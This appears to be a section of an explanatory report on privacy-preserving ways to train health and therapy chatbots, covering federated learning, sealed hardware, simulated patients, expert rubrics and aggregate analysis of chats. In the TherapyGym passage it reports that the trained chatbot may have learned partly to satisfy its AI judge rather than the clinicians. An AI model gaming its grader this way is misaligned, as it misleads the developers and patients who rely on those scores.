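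Federated training can perform nearly as well as training on pooled data. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Federated Large Language Models in Medicine*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model to find medical terms in clinical notes and identify how they relate. The sites exchanged only an adapter of about 42 million weights. On one set of hospital notes, the federated model's F1 score for finding terms was 0.850, against 0.856 for a model trained on the pooled data. Its score for identifying how terms relate was 0.860, while models trained at a single site averaged 0.648.

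The "sites" were existing research collections, so the experiment didn't test whether real hospitals could run the system together. A check on new notes from the Yale New Haven Health System also went well, but it covered only 291 sentences from four patients. Adding noise to the updates lowered performance by about 5% at the highest noise level tested. The team reported the size of the noise but no epsilon, so it isn't clear how much privacy the noise provided.

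Preferences are harder to combine than facts, because two clinics can disagree without either being wrong. Patients at a psychiatric clinic may want exact drug levels, while parents at a children's clinic want reassurance and a phone number. *Global Federated Learning Strategies for Building Efficient Personalized Models* (2026) describes an earlier system whose single shared model got worse as participants' preferences diverged.

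Researchers have tried several ways around this. In *Towards Federated RLHF with Aggregated Client Preference for LLMs* (2024), each participant trains a small model to pick the better of two answers. The server groups participants with similar tastes, merges the models in each group, and uses the merged models to train the chatbot. In *APPA* (2026), the server sends out new answers, and each group returns only the scores its local model gives them. In *Personalized Federated Direct Preference Optimization via LoRA Adapters* (Jiang and Sarkar, 2026), participants share a base model, and each keeps a private adapter for its own preferences. That would let the two clinics disagree, but they would learn less from each other.

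Xue and colleagues built a chatbot closer to therapy, a counseling model called MindChat, but trained it on example answers instead of preferences. They divided 5,700 counseling sessions among ten simulated participants. Language models wrote the sessions from descriptions of problems on public counseling websites, so the experiment put no real client's session at risk but also couldn't show how well the method handles real sessions.

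They also added noise to each participant's updates and reported an epsilon of 1, but their formula sets the noise for a single update, and training ran for 100 rounds. If each participant sends an update every round, a standard method of adding up the privacy loss gives an epsilon of about 12. In a smaller test with two participants, the noise hardly helped. A common membership attack scored 0.72 with the noise and 0.74 without it.

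### What the updates reveal

Keeping conversations at the clinic does not guarantee privacy, because the shared model updates depend on the text. *Recent advances in defending the privacy attacks of large language models*, a review of healthcare applications, notes that these updates can expose large parts of the training data.

Secure aggregation hides each participant's update from the server. Every pair of participants agrees on a secret random number, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts. Suppose three clinics have updates of 2, 5 and −1. The first and second share the number 7, the first and third share 3, and the second and third share 10. These shared numbers cancel when the server adds up what the clinics send, leaving the correct total of 6.

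| Clinic | True update | Masks | What the server receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | +7, +3 | 12 |
| Second | 5 | −7, +10 | 8 |
| Third | −1 | −3, −10 | −14 |
| Total | 6 | 0 | 6 |

The masks cancel, so the server can compute the total without access to any clinic's unmasked update. Real systems mask every number in the update this way, and need extra steps in case a phone loses its connection halfway through.

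*Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients during Federated Learning* (2026) shows that one participant can still recover some of the others' text from the combined update. Secure aggregation therefore works best with differential privacy, which limits what the combined update can reveal. Using both also makes it natural to protect all of a person's conversations together, since the nurse's would all be on her own phone, which would send a single clipped update based on them.

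Federated learning doesn't suit today's chatbots well. The largest models run on the company's servers, so the nurse's words are already on those servers before any training begins, and her phone couldn't train a model that large. The method makes more sense for a group of hospitals that each keep their own records, or for an assistant small enough to run on the phone.

### Sealed hardware

When a model has to run on a server, a company can use confidential computing, which isolates the data in hardware. The processor keeps the data encrypted in memory and decrypts them only inside a protected area that the server's owner is not supposed to be able to inspect. It also produces a signed statement that identifies the software running inside that area. A hospital could check this statement before sending the key that decrypts its patients' conversations.

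This could rule out the human review that OpenAI's contractors do, since no employee or contractor could open the text. The developer would also find it harder to notice bad data or investigate a strange answer. The hospital would still have to trust the chip's maker. In 2025, researchers showed that someone with physical access to a server and fairly cheap equipment could break the protections on Intel and AMD chips.

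Even perfect isolation protects conversations only until the model leaves the protected area. A model trained inside sealed hardware can memorize the nurse's message as easily as one trained anywhere else, then repeat it to a stranger. *Preserving fairness and diagnostic accuracy in private large-scale AI models* notes that training on encrypted data has the same limit, since the finished model's predictions still reveal what it learned.

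Sealed hardware is more useful when it runs DP-SGD. Normally, patients have to trust that the company clipped the gradients and added the noise. If the code is public and the chip's statement matches it, outside experts can check both steps. The hardware then protects the conversations during training, and the noise limits what the model reveals afterward.

### What companies use today

Google's Gboard keyboard is the clearest example of private learning from what people type. Phones train models that predict the next word, and Google combines their updates. In 2023 Google reported that all of Gboard's neural next-word models had differential privacy guarantees, and that it had also trained some of them with secure aggregation. These models are tiny compared with a chatbot, and they learn word patterns that millions of people share.

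Apple has used differential privacy since 2016 to learn which emoji and new words are popular. In 2025 it described using the technique on data from people who had agreed to share analytics, both to find common requests for its custom emoji and to improve model-written sample text. These systems collect noisy signals about trends rather than training a model directly on anyone's conversations.

Both companies also use sealed hardware for AI requests that are too demanding for a phone. Apple announced Private Cloud Compute in 2024, and Google followed with Private AI Compute in 2025. Both systems are meant to answer the user without letting the company read the request, which is almost the opposite of collecting requests for training.

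OpenAI, Anthropic and Google describe using filters, separation from accounts, and opt-outs when they post-train on users' conversations. None of them appears to have announced a differential privacy epsilon for a frontier chatbot or said that it trains one by federated learning. Customers and regulators would welcome either method, so a company would have little reason to hide it, and these companies probably use neither. The likely reason is that private training is slower, weakens the model, and gives a meaningful guarantee only if the company limits how much it learns from each user.

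## Can synthetic conversations and expert feedback replace real users?

Synthetic conversations and expert feedback can replace real users for some kinds of training. Developers can already improve a chatbot's therapy skills without using any patient's words, but the most helpful simulated users were trained on real conversations.

A developer that does not want to use the nurse's conversation has four alternatives. It can have a model invent patients. It can use real conversations to generate new ones. It can pay experts, or use AI judges, to assess answers to prompts that no user wrote. It can also ask people for particular conversations and tell them exactly how it will use what they share.

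### Practicing on invented patients

*TherapyGym* (Huang, Chbeir and colleagues, 2026) describes a Stanford system in which a chatbot practices cognitive behavioral therapy (CBT), which helps people examine and change unhelpful thoughts and habits. Another model plays the patient, following a profile of beliefs, thoughts, emotions and behavior. The researchers used software to expand 106 profiles from an earlier project, Patient-Ψ, to 13,093.

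Each side sends up to five messages. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then scores the chatbot on nine skills, such as pacing and collaboration, from a scale that supervisors use for human therapists. It also checks for four failures: giving a medical opinion, and not addressing a crisis, abuse or trouble functioning in daily life. The reward for a session $d$ is:

$$R(d) = \sum_{i=1}^{9} w_i\, s_i(d) - \sum_{j=1}^{4} \lambda_j\, v_j(d)$$

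Here $s_i$ is the score for a skill, from 0 to 1, and $v_j$ is 1 if the chatbot commits a failure and 0 if it doesn't. The weights $w_i$ and $\lambda_j$ set how much each skill and failure counts. For example, if the skill weights add up to 1, every skill scores 0.6, and a single failure subtracts 0.5, the reward is 0.1.

Clinicians who didn't know which version they were rating gave the chatbot an average skill score of 0.6 before training and 3.6 after it, on a scale of 0 to 6 where 3 means satisfactory. The average rate of the four failures fell from 38% to 20%.

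The chatbot still failed to address a crisis in 20% of sessions, down from 50%, and its failures to address abuse did not fall. Claude put the average failure rate after training at 13%, lower than the clinicians did, so the chatbot may have learned partly to satisfy Claude. When the researchers removed the safety penalty, Claude put the rate at 43%, higher than before training.

This training uses no real patients' transcripts, though the models that play the patients learned from human text, and the original profiles may draw on real cases. The method could teach a chatbot to explore the nurse's fear of relapse, but not to answer her question about lithium, because the reward penalizes medical opinions.

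### Are simulated patients too cooperative?

A model trained to be a helpful assistant tends to remain helpful when it plays a patient. It explains its problem clearly and answers every question, whereas the nurse thanked the chatbot for a vague answer and left. In one check, Huang and colleagues matched all 40 test sessions to the right profile out of ten candidates. They treat this as a sign of accuracy, but few real patients would make themselves so clear in five messages.

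*MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of this cooperativeness on customer service tasks. An assistant built on GPT-5.5 succeeded 63.6% of the time with real users, but 82.4% to 84.4% of the time when leading chatbots played the users. A developer that tested only on simulated users would have greatly overestimated the assistant's performance.

The team, mainly at Meta, therefore trained a model specifically to play users. The model first learned to predict people's next messages from 21.2 million examples in 62 collections. The researchers then identified 13 difficult user habits, such as judging an answer by a standard the user never mentioned, from 2,155 conversations in which users had recorded why they sent each message and what they thought of the reply. They used reinforcement learning to teach the model to show these habits.

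They then froze the simulator and trained an assistant against it. This assistant averaged 29.5 across eight kinds of task, with nine other simulators playing the user, while an assistant trained against GPT-5.5 averaged 26.1. The nine test users were all models and none of the tasks was clinical, so the result doesn't show that patients would notice a difference.

In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) tested their assistants on people. They trained copies of one small assistant, changing only the user simulator. Then 283 participants compared the copies' answers to writing requests of their own. The WildBench column shows how AI judges compared answers to requests from real chats.

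| Who played the user in training | What it took from real chats | Win rate over the untrained assistant on WildBench (%) | Win rate with real people (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model told to act like a user | Summaries of users' goals | 55.4 | 50.6 |
| The same model, after a real opening message | Opening messages as well | 59.9 | Not tested |
| A model fine-tuned on users' messages | Whole conversations | 68.4 | 58.1 |

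Training against the role-playing model produced no measurable benefit with real people. A larger role-playing model didn't help significantly either, but a larger fine-tuned one did. The fine-tuned simulator's advantage was greatest in creative writing and disappeared in math and coding. Developers may therefore need real users more for teaching a chatbot how to respond to people who explain themselves badly than for teaching it medical facts.

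A realistic simulator also brings back a privacy problem. Unlike a chatbot trained only on answers, a simulator learns to write the user's messages, so it is trained to produce details such as the nurse's diagnosis and her sister's hospital stay. The developer can keep the simulator private, but any details it repeats in practice conversations could enter the chatbot's training data.

### Mixing real and synthetic sessions

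One comparison seems to favor adding synthetic data to real data. In *Hybrid Training Approaches for LLMs*, Zhezherau and Yanockin (2024) prepared three versions of GPT-4o-mini to act as CBT counselors. They had GPT-4o play the patient in 50 situations and used a scoring prompt to rate each conversation out of 10.

| Version | Empathy | Relevance |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 8.48 | 8.08 |
| Fine-tuned on "real" sessions | 7.32 | 7.24 |
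| Fine-tuned on "real" and synthetic sessions | 8.64 | 8.66 |

The "real" sessions were role-plays that the researchers had scraped from a video site, so the experiment is weak evidence about actual therapy. The mixed set also had 500 sessions instead of just over 300, and its synthetic part probably resembled the simulated test patients. The study can't show whether the role-plays were needed, because it didn't include a version trained only on synthetic sessions.

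### Generating new text from private conversations

A developer can fine-tune one model on real conversations, have it write new ones, and train the chatbot only on those. The new conversations might keep the kinds of questions that pregnant patients ask without including any real patient's message. But the first model can memorize real conversations during fine-tuning, and this procedure doesn't guarantee that it won't repeat them in the new ones.

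Private generation adds that guarantee. The most direct method fine-tunes the first model with DP-SGD, which limits what the model and everything it writes can reveal. The developer can then read the synthetic conversations, discard bad ones and reuse the rest in ordinary training without weakening the guarantee. This is an advantage over training the chatbot itself with DP-SGD. Rare details will probably still be lost, as is usual with DP-SGD.

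Another method avoids training on the private text. A model writes a batch of invented conversations, and software matches each real conversation to the invented one it most resembles. The software counts the matches for each invented conversation, adds noise to the counts, and has the model write variations on those with the highest totals. Apple's work on improving model-written sample text uses a similar idea.

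*The Canary's Echo* (Meeus, Wutschitz and colleagues, 2025) tests how much synthetic text reveals when the generator has no such protection. The researchers planted texts in collections of film reviews and news stories, repeating each one 12 times, and fine-tuned a model with 7 billion parameters to write similar material. An attacker who saw only the synthetic text then tried to tell which planted texts the model had trained on, and scored 0.71 for film reviews and 0.66 for news, where 0.5 is chance. An attacker with access to the model itself scored above 0.9 on both.

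The clues were mostly small changes in which words appeared next to each other. Long passages from the planted texts almost never reappeared, so this attack could confirm that someone's text was in the data but not recover it. The attacker also had the rest of the real data and four comparison models, which few real attackers would have.

A model memorizes very strange passages but rarely repeats them when asked for a normal film review. The planted texts that left the clearest traces, and so were most at risk, generally began like ordinary examples and then became unusual. The nurse's message roughly fits this pattern, since it begins with a pregnancy and a common worry and ends with a sister's illness and a town of 8,000. However, Meeus and colleagues did not test medical conversations.

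### Having experts write the criteria

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, shows how a developer can use doctors' judgment without patients' conversations. Its 5,000 conversations came from models and from people trying to provoke bad answers, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*. *ClinConsensus* (2026), which introduces a similar Chinese test, reports that 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for the HealthBench conversations, with a median of 11 per conversation.

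Each criterion carries positive or negative points, as *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) explains. GPT-4.1 reads an answer and decides which criteria it meets, and the score is the total divided by the most points an answer could earn. A physician might write these for the nurse's first message:

| Invented criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Advises her not to stop lithium on her own | +10 |
| Suggests contacting her prescriber this week | +7 |
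| Asks where she lives before explaining what she must tell her employer | +5 |
| Tells her that lithium carries no risk in pregnancy | −9 |

An answer that meets the second and third criteria earns 12 of 22 points (55%). If it also meets the last criterion, its score falls to 14%.

OpenAI built HealthBench as a test, but a developer could write new criteria in the same form and use the scores as training rewards. These rewards would encourage flattery much less than a user's thumbs-up does. The developer could also reward good crisis responses without waiting for a real user to have a crisis.

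Writing grading criteria may also be a better use of doctors' time than writing example answers. National Law Review's *HealthBench* reports that physicians working without AI scored lower on the test than the best models of 2025. The models may have given better advice, or the criteria may favor long, thorough answers that a busy doctor wouldn't write. If the criteria favor length, a chatbot trained on them would learn to mention everything.

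The scoring can also hide a serious omission. The answer that earned 55% never told the nurse to keep taking her lithium. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports that models' worst-case scores on HealthBench were a third lower than their averages, and that the models were unreliable at handling emergencies and asking for missing information. A developer using such scores as rewards could require an answer to meet certain criteria before it earns points for any others.

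No criterion can cover what the physician didn't anticipate, such as a patient misunderstanding a correct answer. The score also measures only the answer, so it can't show whether the nurse called her prescriber.

### Can an AI judge stand in for the expert?

Training may involve millions of answers, too many for doctors to score. An AI judge can apply doctors' criteria at that scale, but it makes mistakes. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) compared GPT-4.1's decisions with physicians' on 3,000 HealthBench answers. GPT-4.1's average F1 score for "met" and "not met" was 0.71, almost exactly what OpenAI had reported.

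Some of that gap reflects disagreement among experts. In TherapyGym, Claude's skill scores correlated with clinicians' scores at 0.56, while two clinicians' scores for the same sessions correlated at 0.58. Claude therefore agreed with clinicians about as well as they agreed with each other. But a single judge repeats its mistakes in every training session, so the chatbot can learn them, while two clinicians tend to make different mistakes.

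Don-Yehiya and colleagues' test of revised answers showed that AI judges are also poor at recognizing what a particular user wanted. Expert criteria would help with lithium, but neither those criteria nor an AI judge would reliably reveal that the nurse found an answer too vague.

### Finding failures without training on the chats

A developer can study real conversations to learn where its chatbot fails, then build training examples without using the conversations themselves. Anthropic's Clio does the first step (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024). One model summarizes each conversation and leaves out private details. Software groups similar summaries and drops any group with too few conversations or accounts. A model then describes each remaining group, and another removes descriptions that still contain private information.

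Suppose Clio finds that many people ask about psychiatric drugs in pregnancy, and the chatbot often refuses to answer. Anthropic could ask clinicians to write prompts and criteria on that subject without showing them anyone's chat. The company has already used Clio to find conversations that its safety filters wrongly flagged or missed.

Clio's analysis costs about $49 per 100,000 conversations. It correctly categorized 94% of 19,476 synthetic chats whose topics the researchers knew. These results don't establish how well it finds rare problems, since its minimum group size is meant to hide small groups.

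Clio relies on models following instructions to protect users' privacy. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) tested a local copy of Clio on invented medical chats and found that its layers of protection could fail together and expose a patient's medical history. Anthropic told the researchers that it was exploring better filters and tighter limits on access. According to Anthropic's *Enabling independent research*, three outside institutions have since used the tool, now called Anthropic Insights, for their own studies, and the company commissioned a further privacy audit. The auditors could not identify any user, but Annamalai and colleagues argue that the audit did not rule out their attack.

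Google's *Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) offers a mathematical privacy guarantee instead. It adds noise when it groups conversations and again when it counts how many are in each group. For each sampled conversation, a model picks up to five keywords from a fixed list, and the software adds noise to the keyword counts. Another model describes each group using only its most common keywords, so it never receives a conversation it could leak.

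This protection removes a lot of detail. Without noise, the descriptions covered 91% of the topics that a Clio-like system found. At the loosest privacy setting, with a total epsilon of at least 16, they covered 72%. At the strictest, with an epsilon of at least 4, they covered 8%, and the number of groups had fallen from about 3,700 to 300. A question as unusual as the nurse's would probably be among the first to disappear. The guarantee also covers only one conversation at a time, not everything a user has written.

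AI judges nevertheless preferred Urania's descriptions to the unprotected ones in most comparisons, perhaps because they were shorter and more focused. Google has since used the method on real conversations about image generation, according to *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026). Losing the rare topics matters little when a developer is studying common requests, but much more when the developer is looking for the few users in a crisis.

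Neither system removes the need to collect conversations. The developer still holds the logs, and a court could still demand them.

### Asking for a particular conversation

Specific consent means agreeing to a stated use of particular material. A company could show the nurse her conversation a week later, explain that it wants to improve advice about psychiatric drugs in pregnancy, and tell her who would read the text and how long the company would keep it. She could delete the sentences about her sister before agreeing, which an ordinary training setting doesn't let her do.

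Researchers already recruit people this way on a small scale. For example, the people who were paid to share their ChatGPT histories knew that researchers would study the conversations. Suh and colleagues recruited people online to have new conversations, and chose writing tasks partly to avoid collecting personal information. That choice protects participants, but health developers need the personal details that the researchers avoided.

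Payment alone does not make consent specific, because a patient who sold a therapy recording to an anonymous buyer could not have known who would use it.

People in crisis are the hardest group to ask for donated conversations. Asking during the conversation would be intrusive. Asking after they recover is kinder, but it leaves out everyone who does not recover or never returns. Donated conversations may therefore overrepresent people who got better, whether because of the chatbot or something else.

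### Comparing the substitutes

The table includes aggregate analysis because it can guide the other methods, although it doesn't train a model itself.

| Substitute | Realism | Cost | Privacy | Rare crises | Evidence that it works as well as real users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented patients | Low; often too clear and cooperative | Low | Strong, if the profiles don't copy real people | As many as needed, but only the kinds someone imagines | Better therapy ratings in TherapyGym; no gain with real people in Suh and colleagues' test |
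| Simulators and text based on real chats | Higher | Moderate | Real chats still needed; leaks possible without a formal guarantee | Private generation tends to lose them | Better than role-play with real people, but on writing tasks |
| Experts and AI judges | Good on clinical standards, weak on what users want | High for experts, low for AI judges | Strong, if the prompts are invented | Good, if experts write the cases | Better scores, but not proof of better health |
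| Donated conversations | High, but donors may be unusual | Moderate to high | Best consent; storage and memorization risks remain | Weak | Little for health or therapy |
| Aggregate analysis | Real, but only in summary | Low | No training on chats, but the developer keeps them | Small groups disappear | Does not apply |

None of these studies trained one version of a health chatbot on real patients' conversations and another on a substitute, then tested both with real patients. The studies therefore don't prove that a substitute performs equally well, or that a health chatbot needs millions of patients' conversations.

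Invented patients and expert criteria already seem good enough to teach a chatbot the medical part of the nurse's question. Psychiatrists and obstetricians know what a safe answer about lithium must include, and they can write hundreds of variations. They are less likely to predict that a user will ask about her job in the same message, or that she will accept an answer that didn't help her. A developer would probably still need some real conversations to teach a chatbot to handle that, but it could begin with a few hundred from women who had agreed to this use.
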